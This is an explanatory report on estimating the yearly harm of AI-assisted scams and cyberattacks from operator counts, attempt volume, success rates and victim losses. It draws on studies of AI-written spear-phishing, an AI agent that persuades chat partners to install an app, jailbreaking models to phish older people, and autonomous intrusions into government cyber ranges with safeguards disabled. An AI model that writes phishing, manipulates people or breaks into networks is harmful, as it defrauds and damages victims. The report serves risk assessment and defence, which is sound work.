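# Estimating the total harm of AI-assisted attacks from success rates, volume and victim losses

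## The basic calculation and its terms

The aggregate expected harm of a type of attack is the predicted average damage it does per year, totaled across all attackers and victims. Analysts estimate it for scams, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and other common cybercrime, and some now estimate how AI systems change it. Most of these attacks do modest damage individually. A scam, for example, may cost its victim a few thousand dollars. The total grows large because criminals make a great many attempts. An AI system that writes better messages, or writes them for almost nothing, can raise the total without making any single attack severe.

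Suppose an assessor at an AI company or a government institute runs a test and finds that people fall for a scam message twice as often when a language model has helped to write it. How much more harm follows in a year? The test result alone cannot settle that. If five people run the scam, a doubling hardly matters; if thousands do, it may matter a great deal. The assessor also needs to know how many people run it, how often they try and what a victim loses. The standard calculation multiplies these quantities for each type of attack and adds up the results:

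**H = sum over attack types of (operators × attempts per operator × success rate per attempt × loss per victim)**

An operator is a person or group that carries out attacks. An attempt is one try against one target, such as one message to one person or one intrusion into one network. Attempts per operator are counted over a year. The success rate per attempt is the probability that an attempt ends in a loss to the victim, so a click on a link or a friendly reply does not count as a success. Loss per victim is the average harm from one successful attempt, measured in money. Multiplying the number of operators by attempts per operator gives the volume, which is the total number of attempts in a year.

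Some analysts start from volume and use three terms. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer four, because AI can affect volume both by giving more people a reason to attack and by letting each of them work faster. Someone who studies criminal recruitment may have a view on the number of operators but not on how many messages each operator can send.

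### An invented scam

The figures below are made up and deliberately round. Here every contact with a person counts as one attempt.

| Term | Unit | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | people or groups | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts per operator | contacts per year | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | victims per contact | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Loss per victim | dollars | 5,000 | 5,000 |
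| Victims | people per year | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Aggregate expected harm | dollars per year | 100 million | 600 million |

Without AI, 2,000 operators make 20 million contacts a year. One contact in a thousand succeeds, which gives 20,000 victims, and at $5,000 each they lose $100 million. AI assistance then doubles the success rate and triples the number of contacts. This raises the yearly total sixfold, to $600 million, even though each victim still loses $5,000 and 998 contacts in every thousand still fail.

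### Baseline and uplift

The $100 million is the baseline, the yearly harm without AI assistance. Uplift is the change from the baseline that AI assistance causes. Analysts usually quote it as a ratio, which in this example is 2 for the success rate, 3 for the number of contacts and 6 for the total harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies such ratios to nine kinds of cyberattack, using "efficacy uplift" for the ratio of success rates and "volume uplift" for the ratio of volumes.

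The AI-caused increase in harm is $600 million minus $100 million, or $500 million, because the scammers would have taken the first $100 million anyway. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies, defines the increase the same way, subtracting baseline harm from AI-assisted harm for each type of attack and adding up the differences. An assessor needs both the ratio and the baseline, because the same sixfold uplift on a scam that costs victims $1 million a year adds only $5 million.

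The $500 million increase comes partly from better messages and partly from more of them. Doubling the success rate alone would add $100 million, and tripling the contacts alone would add $200 million. The remaining $200 million arises only when the extra contacts also succeed at the higher rate, so it belongs to neither change by itself. In their study of nine cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues divide the increase on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied ratios into sums. By that rule, the doubling accounts for about 39% of the increase here and the tripling for 61%. Other rules would be defensible, but the choice matters less to the assessor with the message test than the fact that the test covers only the success rate. An assessor who holds volume fixed would report $100 million and miss four fifths of the increase.

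Nobody can observe the baseline any longer. Murray and colleagues define it as a world in which attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to help them, and estimate it largely from statistics for the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. More recent fraud figures already include some AI-assisted scams, so an assessor who multiplies them by the full uplift counts part of AI's effect twice.

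The $500 million increase in the table also depends on every operator using AI. If only half do, the 1,000 who use it cause $300 million of harm and the other 1,000 cause $50 million, so the increase is $250 million. A company deciding whether to release another AI system may instead want to measure the increase from the harm already occurring with existing systems. If those systems had raised the scam's harm to $450 million, a new one that raised it to $600 million would add $150 million. An estimate should state which starting point it uses.

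### Matching the units

Multiplying the number of operators by contacts per operator per year, victims per contact and dollars per victim gives dollars per year. This is the right unit for an expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that, for engineering risks in general, an expected loss is a probability per year multiplied by a consequence in money. Checking the units is trivial when one person has invented all the numbers, but in practice the terms come from different sources that count different things.

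A campaign is a set of attempts that an operator launches together, using shared preparation. Suppose the scammers send their messages in campaigns of 1,000. Without AI, each operator then runs 10 campaigns a year, for a total of 20,000 across all operators. At a success rate of 0.1% per contact, about 63% of campaigns have at least one victim. An assessor who mistakes this 63% for the success rate per contact and multiplies it by 20 million contacts gets 12.6 million victims, more than 600 times too many. The 63% should be multiplied by the 20,000 campaigns, which gives about 12,600 successful ones. The loss must then also be measured per successful campaign, at roughly $7,900, because some campaigns have several victims.

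Murray and colleagues faced this problem when they modelled access brokers, criminals who steal login details and sell them to other criminals. A broker's phishing campaign may send thousands of fraudulent emails, but in their model an attack begins when one recipient clicks. They therefore set the success rate of the shared preparation to 100% and applied probabilities only to the steps against a single target.

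A count of contacts can far exceed the count of attempts, because many contacts with a computer network are like a burglar trying one door handle and walking on. A single incident can also have many victims. One breach at a payment company, for example, may expose thousands of customers to fraud, so multiplying the number of incidents by the loss per victim would greatly underestimate the total loss.

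Adding up attack types introduces a different error, double counting. The access broker causes some harm directly, since the victim has to clean up its computers. More harm follows when a buyer uses the stolen login details in a ransomware attack, and Murray and colleagues include an estimate of that harm in the broker's total. If a firm loses $1 million in such an attack and the assessor also has a separate line for ransomware, the loss is counted under both, and the total includes $2 million. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap in their own estimate, which adds attack types as though they were separate. They suggest that later versions use a tree of linked steps and count harm only where a chain of steps ends.

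### Where the method comes from

Insurers have long split their losses into frequency, the number of claims, and severity, the size of a claim. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook by actuaries, sets out the usual version, the collective risk model. The total loss S in a period is

**S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N**

where N is the uncertain number of claims and each X is the size of one claim. If all claims follow the same distribution and their sizes do not depend on how many there are, the expected total is the expected number of claims multiplied by the mean claim. In the invented scam, N is the number of victims. Splitting the total in this way lets an analyst trace a cause to the part it affects: inflation makes claims larger, for example, without making them more frequent.

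The same model gives the spread around the expected total. If victims fall for the baseline scam independently and each loses exactly $5,000, the standard deviation of the yearly total is only about $0.7 million on an expected $100 million, because random variation nearly cancels out across so many small losses. Almost all the uncertainty about a real scam's total would come from not knowing the values of the four terms.

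Nuclear engineers faced the opposite situation, because they had hardly any past disasters to count. By 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and combine them into an overall risk. The resulting study of 1975 was the first probabilistic risk assessment. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the US nuclear regulator, criticism was so harsh that the government disavowed the study's executive summary, and the method recovered only after a major reactor accident. Analysts of cyberattacks also use chains of events. They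 estimate the probability that each step in an intrusion succeeds, given that the earlier steps did, and multiply these probabilities.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the approach its best-known formulation, defining risk as a "set of triplets" made up of what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The formula for H reduces that set to one number, which loses the distinction between frequent small losses and rare large ones. A scam that takes $100 million a year in small sums has the same H as a 10% yearly chance of a single $1 billion disaster, though few governments would treat the two alike.

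Information security has its own version of this calculation, called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, the standard that defines FAIR's terms, multiplies the yearly number of hostile acts against an asset by the probability that such an act causes a loss. This gives the yearly number of losses, each of which has a magnitude in money. FAIR estimates what one organisation stands to lose. An estimate of aggregate harm starts with the operators and follows their attempts to all the victims, so it needs a separate term for the number of operators, which a single company can mostly ignore.

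### What the simple product assumes

Multiplying averages gives the right total only if the terms are independent, meaning that high values of one don't tend to occur with high or low values of another. Suppose half of the 2,000 baseline operators send 19,000 messages each and succeed with 0.05% of them, while the other half send 1,000 tailored messages each and succeed with 0.15%. The averages across operators are still 10,000 messages and a 0.1% success rate. But the mass senders find 9,500 victims and the others find 1,500, for a total of 11,000 victims and $55 million in losses, a little over half of the formula's result. Averaging the success rate over attempts instead of operators corrects the total in this case, but the assessor has to know that the two groups exist.

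Insurance data suggest that such links matter in practice. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) reports a significant negative association between the number and the size of claims in real policies, and finds that ignoring it can bias an insurer's decisions. For AI-assisted attacks, the more worrying link is probably a positive one. Murray and colleagues, in their methodology paper, expect a higher success rate to attract more operators, but they do not measure the effect. If the doubled success rate of the invented scam attracted 20% more operators, harm with AI would be $720 million instead of $600 million.

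The product also assumes that the average loss stays fixed as the number of victims grows. The table uses the same $5,000 loss for the 100,000 additional victims as for the original 20,000, which makes the AI-caused increase $500 million. But the scammers may already have been reaching the people with the most to lose. If the additional victims lost $2,000 each, the increase would be $200 million. If AI let operators go after richer targets, it could exceed $500 million.

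The formula further assumes that the victim pool, the people the scam can reach, is unlimited, so the sixty-millionth contact of the year works as well as the first. It also assumes that nobody reacts as attempts increase: banks do not tighten their checks, and operators do not switch to a scam that pays better. Anterola and colleagues set the defensive benefits of AI to zero in their calculation, which is why they describe the result as gross harm, not net.

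## Success per attempt: what tests measure

Researchers can seldom measure the success rate per attempt directly, because that would mean taking money from strangers or breaking into real companies. Their tests stop at an earlier step, such as a click, a reply or a file captured on a simulated network. An assessor then has to estimate how often an attack that gets that far would cause a loss.

### From a delivered message to lost money

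A fraudulent email has to get through several steps. It must reach the inbox, and the recipient must open it, click the link and answer, usually by typing in a password or a card number. The criminal must then turn that answer into money. The success rate per attempt is a product:

**success rate = P(delivered) × P(opened) × P(clicked) × P(answered) × P(money lost)**

Each probability after the first is conditional: it covers only the cases that got through the previous step. Suppose half of a scammer's emails reach the inbox and recipients open 40% of those. Of the people who open an email, 5% click a link, 20% of those who click type in their details, and the scammer gets money from a quarter of those who type them in. The success rate is then 0.05%, or one loss per 2,000 emails. The click rate is 1% of emails sent or 5% of emails opened, so using it as the success rate would overestimate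 harm by a factor of 20 or 100.

The best-known measurement of a whole chain is *Spamalytics* (2008), for which Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam for criminals. They changed the links in some of its outgoing messages to lead to websites they ran. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy, and the researchers' version of the site showed an error message whenever a visitor tried to pay. The other two campaigns posed as an electronic greeting card and an April Fool's joke, and urged people to download a program that would have infected their computers. The researchers replaced that program with a harmless one.

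| Stage | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fool's joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Final step | 28 tried to buy | 316 ran the program | 225 ran the program |
| Final steps per visit | 0.27% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

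The pharmacy campaign produced one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million addresses. Only one visitor in 376 tried to buy, so counting each visit as a sale would have given a figure 376 times too high. For the greeting card, the same mistake would have given a figure only 12 times too high. Even with the same senders in the same year, clicks did not turn into completed scams at a fixed rate. The rate depends on what the victim has to do after clicking, and running a free program is a smaller step than paying for pills.

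The researchers could not see how many messages landed in spam folders or how many people opened them. An attempted purchase is also not necessarily a loss, since the buyer might have received the pills, and email filters have changed a lot since 2008. Still, few later studies of scam messages track the steps from message to purchase this far.

### Clicks on AI-written email

Most experiments with AI-written messages measure only whether people click a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. A control group received an ordinary scam email. A second group received an email written by human experts that offered a research collaboration. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information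 about each person and wrote a tailored message. The tool did the same for the fourth group, but a human could step in to improve its work. The click rates were 12% for the control email, 54% for both the experts' email and the automated emails, and 56% for the emails with human help.

The automated emails in this experiment drew 4.5 times as many clicks as ordinary spam but no more than the experts' email, so the uplift from AI is either 4.5 or 1, depending on what the operators would have sent without it. The uplift is closer to 4.5 for a gang that sends the same crude message to millions, and closer to 1 for a skilled group that studies its targets. AI would help the skilled group mainly by saving labour. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the tool tailored each message to one person while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group of recipients.

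Each group had only about 25 people, so the control group's 12% amounts to three clicks, and the uplift of 4.5 has a rough 95% interval of 1.5 to 14. The control rate also varies between experiments. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a similar experiment with 112 people, 19% to 28% of recipients clicked in generic emails and 30% to 44% clicked in emails written by GPT-4, an earlier model. An uplift should compare groups within the same experiment, because dividing the later study's 54% by the earlier study's control rate would give only 1.9 to 2.8.

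The 54% itself should not go into the harm formula. In the invented scam, with 20 million contacts a year and a loss of $5,000 per victim, the formula would then give $54 billion of harm, even with no increase in volume. That is more than three times the total losses from all types of internet crime reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues give as $16.6 billion.

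The rate is so high partly because the experiment removed some of the usual obstacles. The participants had signed up for what they thought were targeted marketing emails, and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. The researchers had also reworked the control email until email programs stopped blocking it. Even the control email drew clicks at roughly 900 times the rate of the Storm pharmacy messages that mail servers accepted. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of this gap comes from recruitment, delivery or the message.

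In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on older people. They recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people clicked a link. Each email is a separate attempt, so the success rate per attempt is about 4.5%, although 11% of the volunteers clicked. The study included no emails written without AI, so it cannot measure uplift.

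Eight of the 91 emails written by Meta's models drew a click, and none of the 40 written by DeepSeek's did. These samples are too small to show that Meta's models write more persuasive scams, because no clicks in 40 emails is compatible with a true click rate of up to about 9%, which is the rate for Meta's emails.

One of the 12 people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. That attempt would count as a success by any measure based on clicks or replies, although it caused no loss.

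It is hard to tell whether using volunteers makes the measured success rate too high or too low. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their volunteers were warier than usual, because they knew they were in a study about email and received several messages within a few days. The 2024 recruits were expecting marketing emails and may have been less wary. People also differ in how easily they are scammed, which matters more when operators reach a large share of the victim pool.

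A message may work less well once many people have seen it. Heiding and colleagues first tried using spam from their own inboxes as a control email, but many email programs blocked it, often because users had already reported the same text or links. Heiding and Lermen argue that language models can evade such filters by writing each email from scratch. More emails would then get through, but people can still learn to recognise an offer of free coffee however it is worded. An estimate of yearly harm should therefore use the average success rate over the whole year, but a test lasting a few days measures the rate only while the trick is new.

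### A week of conversation

In some of the costliest scams, the criminal talks to the victim for weeks before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies one such scam, romance-baiting, in which a supposed friend or lover draws the victim into a fake investment. The paper divides the scam into three stages. Workers contact large numbers of people (the "hook") and build trust with those who respond (the "line"). Senior criminals then persuade the victim to pay (the "sinker").

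The experiment covered the middle stage. Participants chatted by text for seven days with two strangers they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people in the analysis, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human, an uplift of about 2.5. Participants also reported trusting the AI partner more.

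Those percentages correspond to about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Each participant met both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with both. In an exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large is 3% if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and 18% if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and ten of the 32 enrolled participants dropped out.

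The human partners were a weak baseline too. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and that many work under threat. If such workers could persuade 30% of the participants, the uplift would be about 1.5. Many scammers also already use AI. All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT in their daily operations. For gangs that already use AI, the relevant uplift is from AI-assisted workers to a fully automated agent, which the experiment did not measure.

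The 46% applies only to people who have agreed to talk to a stranger and are still talking a week later, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one contact in 100 responds to the first message, one in ten of those is still talking after a week, and one in 20 of the people who would install the app goes on to lose money. The AI agent would then find 23 victims per million contacts and the human partner nine. These counts depend heavily on the three guesses, but the ratio between them stays at about 2.5 because the same guesses apply to both.

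A test that stops early can therefore give a usable uplift even when it provides little information about the loss rate, but only if AI leaves the other steps unchanged. It may not. The additional people whom a better conversationalist wins over could be more doubtful, and so more likely to back out when the subject turns to money. If they lost money half as often as the others, the uplift in victims would be 1.8 instead of 2.5.

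### Intrusions into simulated networks

Some tests of hacking ability use a cyber range, a computer network that researchers build as a target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a range called "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it simulates a small company's network, with around 20 machines in four sections. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) splits this attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

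A full completion requires every step to succeed, so its probability is a product:

**P(full completion) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₃₂**

As with the email, each term is conditional on the steps before it. Raising every term from 95% to 98.4% raises the product from 19% to 60%. A small gain in reliability at each step can triple the success rate of the whole attack, so a model's score on separate hacking exercises is a poor guide to whether it can finish an intrusion.

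Using each step's average success rate, instead of its probability of success given that the earlier steps worked, can produce large errors. Suppose two steps each work against half of all networks. If the same badly run networks are vulnerable to both, the pair succeeds half the time, but multiplying the averages gives a quarter. Where no test covers a step, assessors may ask specialists to judge it. For example, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated that a gang had a 30–35% chance of creating working malware with the models of the time, compared with 25% without AI.

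Attackers can complete some stages in more than one way. An intruder may get into a network through a phishing email or a software flaw, and needs only one of them to work. If phishing has a 10% chance of working and the flaw has a 20% chance, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The Last Ones leaves this stage out because the model starts with access to the network. An operator who gets into 28% of networks and then completes the attack in 20% of those has a success rate per attempt of 5.6%.

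Partial progress is difficult to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but never finished. Losses are not proportional to the number of steps completed, though a criminal who gets far enough to steal passwords may be able to sell them.

### Ten runs and their uncertainty

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The table gives the main results on this range and on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December. The last column shows exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

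| Model | Range | Full completions | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

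GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, an observed rate of 20%. The interval contains the true rates that fit reasonably well with that result. It runs from about 3%, where two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 56%, where two or fewer would be equally rare. The upper end is 22 times the lower end, so the estimate of total harm would be uncertain by that factor even if the other terms of the harm formula were known perfectly. With 20 successes in 100 runs, the interval would shrink to 13–29%.

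Sources disagree on GPT-5.5's success count. Anterola and colleagues take 2 of 10 from OpenAI's report on the model, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 of 10. The extra success raises the estimated success rate, and therefore the estimated harm, by half. The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview also overlap widely, but there is other evidence of a real improvement. The newer version completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier version had never completed it.

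These intervals cover only the chance variation between runs of the same test. Ten runs against The Last Ones are ten attempts on one network, but the harm formula requires an average success rate over all the networks that criminals attack. More runs on the same range would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to that average.

### Defenders, safeguards and budgets

A real network may have someone watching it, but AISI states that its ranges at the time lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. Detection could sharply lower the success rate of a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps, a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. The lower figure would not apply to the many small companies that have nobody who would notice an intruder.

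The success rate also depends on how much computing the operator pays for. AISI measures this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and allowed up to 100 million per run. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes within one budget might therefore finish with a larger one. The success rate and the number of attempts in the harm formula are linked, because an operator with a fixed amount of money can make many cheap attempts or fewer expensive ones. An estimate that combines the success rate of 100-million-token runs with the number of attempts someone could afford at 10 million would be mistaken.

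For the Zero Energy tests, AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with an attack. A criminal using the public version would have to get around them and would presumably succeed less often. Criminals can instead download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, but these models are less capable. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the best of them trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on the range The Last Ones. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had not finished the range in any of its 15 runs.

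### When a model succeeds every time

AISI built the Zero Energy network because its earlier ranges had become too easy. The new network has stronger security and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that it took five months to build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

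The change from no successes to success in every run may matter less in the harm formula than it seems. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but it could nearly complete The Last Ones. Suppose that 70% of the networks criminals attack resemble The Last Ones and 30% resemble Zero Energy, and that the criminals already have access. GPT-5.6 Sol would then succeed in about 70% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in nearly all of them, an uplift of about 1.4. If instead 10% resembled The Last Ones and 90% resembled Zero Energy, the uplift would be about ten. The range tests don't show which mix is closer to the truth.

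A model that solves Zero Energy may still fail against other targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, set GPT-6 Astra to attack real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The uplift from Sol to Astra was thus a factor of 4.5 on the easy challenges but only 2 on the medium ones.

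Once a model succeeds every time against a given kind of network, its success rate cannot rise further, and the range can no longer measure improvement. Going from 60% to 100% multiplies expected harm by at most 1.7 if nothing else changes. The other terms are not close to any such limit, and Zero Energy does not reduce the uncertainty about them. A median cost of $168 suggests that many criminals could afford an attempt, but it does not establish how many of them can obtain such a model without safeguards, how many networks they would attack with it, or how much money they would take from each.

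## Volume: how many operators, and how many attempts each

Volume is harder to measure than success. Researchers can test success rates by sending emails or building a practice network, but they can't use an experiment to find out how many people commit fraud or how many strangers each of them contacts in a year. Criminals hide both numbers, and victims know only about the attempts that reached them. Nine specialists who estimated AI's effect on one type of attack for Murray and colleagues disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of operators, than about probabilities.

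### What counts as one operator

Even with full access to a criminal organisation, an assessor would have to decide who counts as an operator. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of a scam company in Myanmar, with about 300 staff. Some 87% of them contacted strangers and chatted with those who replied. The other 13% managed the business, talked victims into paying, laundered the money and ran the computers. The division counts as one operator if an operator is a group, about 300 if every member of staff is an operator, and about 260 if only those who contact and chat with strangers are.

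An operator can be a single worker or a whole division, as long as attempts per operator uses the same unit. If each of a division's 260 workers makes 10,000 contacts a year, the division makes 2.6 million. An assessor who took the number of workers from one source and the whole division's yearly contacts from another, then multiplied the two, would get 676 million.

Counting accounts is a poor way to count the people or groups behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam group, probably based in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used a network of ChatGPT accounts to run investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Separate estimates for those scams would count the group four times, unless the assessor divided its working time among them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that some operators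 also use several companies' models. Adding up accounts across companies counts those operators more than once.

### Counting people who hide

Estimating the number of scam perpetrators from arrests is circular, because calculating the share caught already requires an estimate of the total. The result also depends heavily on that share. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. At exactly 0.05%, 100 arrests would imply 200,000 perpetrators, while at 0.02% they would imply 500,000.

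Raids produce larger counts. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), says that about 7,000 people left scam centres on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks in February 2025. But centres often reopen or move after a raid and quickly recruit replacements, so more people can pass through them than work there on any one day. If a centre keeps 1,000 desks filled and each worker stays six months, 2,000 people work there in a year but do only 1,000 full years of work between them. An assessor who knows the number of attempts per full working year should multiply it by 1,000 rather than 2,000.

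OHCHR estimates the total workforce of South-East Asia's scam centres at 300,000 or more, from 66 countries. The German broadcaster DW reports the same figure from the UN's migration agency, but as the number of people working under coercion, from more than 80 countries. The two descriptions can both be exact only if every worker is coerced, and OHCHR says that criminal networks also supply managers and other staff. OHCHR also says that detailed data are hard to get, partly because officials do not screen everyone who leaves. A police spokesman objected to the UN's earlier figure of 100,000 for Cambodia and asked where it had come from, according to Cyprus Mail's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into SE Asia scam centres* (2023).

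Forums give exact counts of accounts, but these are less useful for estimating the number of operators. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected eight years of posts from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion site on the anonymity network Tor, and found 50,761 accounts. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud, running from hacking tools and stolen card data to forged documents and money laundering. Of the accounts, 71.6% had posted in only one stage, and 89 had posted in all three of the later stages and at least one earlier stage. An assessor's count could therefore differ by a factor of about 570, depending on whether it includes everyone involved or only people who might carry out a whole fraud alone.

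Neither number is a count of active criminals. Among accounts that posted in only one or two stages, the median account posted twice and was active for less than a day. One person can open several accounts, and many fraudsters presumably never post.

Capture-recapture, a method best known from counting wild animals, estimates a hidden population from the overlap between two samples:

**population ≈ first sample × second sample ÷ number in both**

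Suppose police identify 200 scammers in spring and 100 in autumn, and four people are on both lists. The spring list contained 4% of the people found in autumn, so it presumably contained about 4% of all scammers, which puts the total at about 5,000. Two matches would have given 10,000 and eight would have given 2,500, so the estimate depends heavily on a few chance matches.

*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) cites studies that applied methods of this kind to police records and to marijuana growers. The simple formula assumes that every member of the population is equally likely to appear on a list, and *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) warns that arrests seldom meet this assumption. In a population of 10,000 scammers, for example, 1,000 might be careless and have a 10% chance of appearing on each list, while the other 9,000 are careful and have a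 0.1% chance. Each list would hold about 109 names, with about ten on both, nearly all of them careless. The formula would give a population of about 1,200, roughly an eighth of the true number.

Companies share leads about the accounts they ban. OpenAI, for example, began its Poipet investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. If the number of operators is estimated from the overlap between two AI companies' ban lists, shared leads make the estimate too low by putting the same groups on both lists, while operators who come back under new names push it too high.

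The number of banned accounts is even harder to interpret on its own. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It bans accounts for reasons including breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported regions, so most of these users may have committed no crime. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) covers only 832 accounts, which the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The report leaves out cases with too little detail to study, so 832 undercounts even the accounts Anthropic caught.

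Bans also miss criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers or make requests that look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of the conversations.

The UN figure is probably the most useful of these counts for scams run from compounds, because it covers people in the same trade at roughly the same time. It leaves out small operators who work from home elsewhere, and the other methods do not reliably count them.

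### How many offenders use AI, and for what

Estimates of the share of offenders who use AI range from almost none to all of them, depending on where researchers look. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 scam-compound insiders, all of whom used it. The researchers found these interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and several may have come from the same compounds, so the result doesn't show that the true share is at least about 90%, as it would if the sample were random.

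The insiders described AI mainly as a writing aid. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, or used AI to polish their own drafts or translate them into languages they did not speak. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described attempts to automate the work, such as having a model write varied opening messages or letting one worker hold several conversations at once.

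On the forum Dread, AI terms appear in 0.30% of posts and comments, and 62% of those are in the hacking community. Sundriyal and colleagues found three mentions in the community about attacks on banks and five in the one about laundering. This is weak evidence that few fraudsters use AI, because a worker who pastes chats into ChatGPT all day has little reason to mention it there. The FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, but many victims cannot know whether a model wrote the messages they received.

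To study how offenders use AI, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of criminal forums for AI-related words. They found 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed about 3,200 by hand. AI was of most practical use in schemes that already relied on automation and earned little per attempt: spam websites that collect advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming. Beginners gained little, because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong and they could already get ready-made attack scripts.

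In a later sample, which ran to July 2026, forum users widely adopted Claude for routine coding from January. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results.

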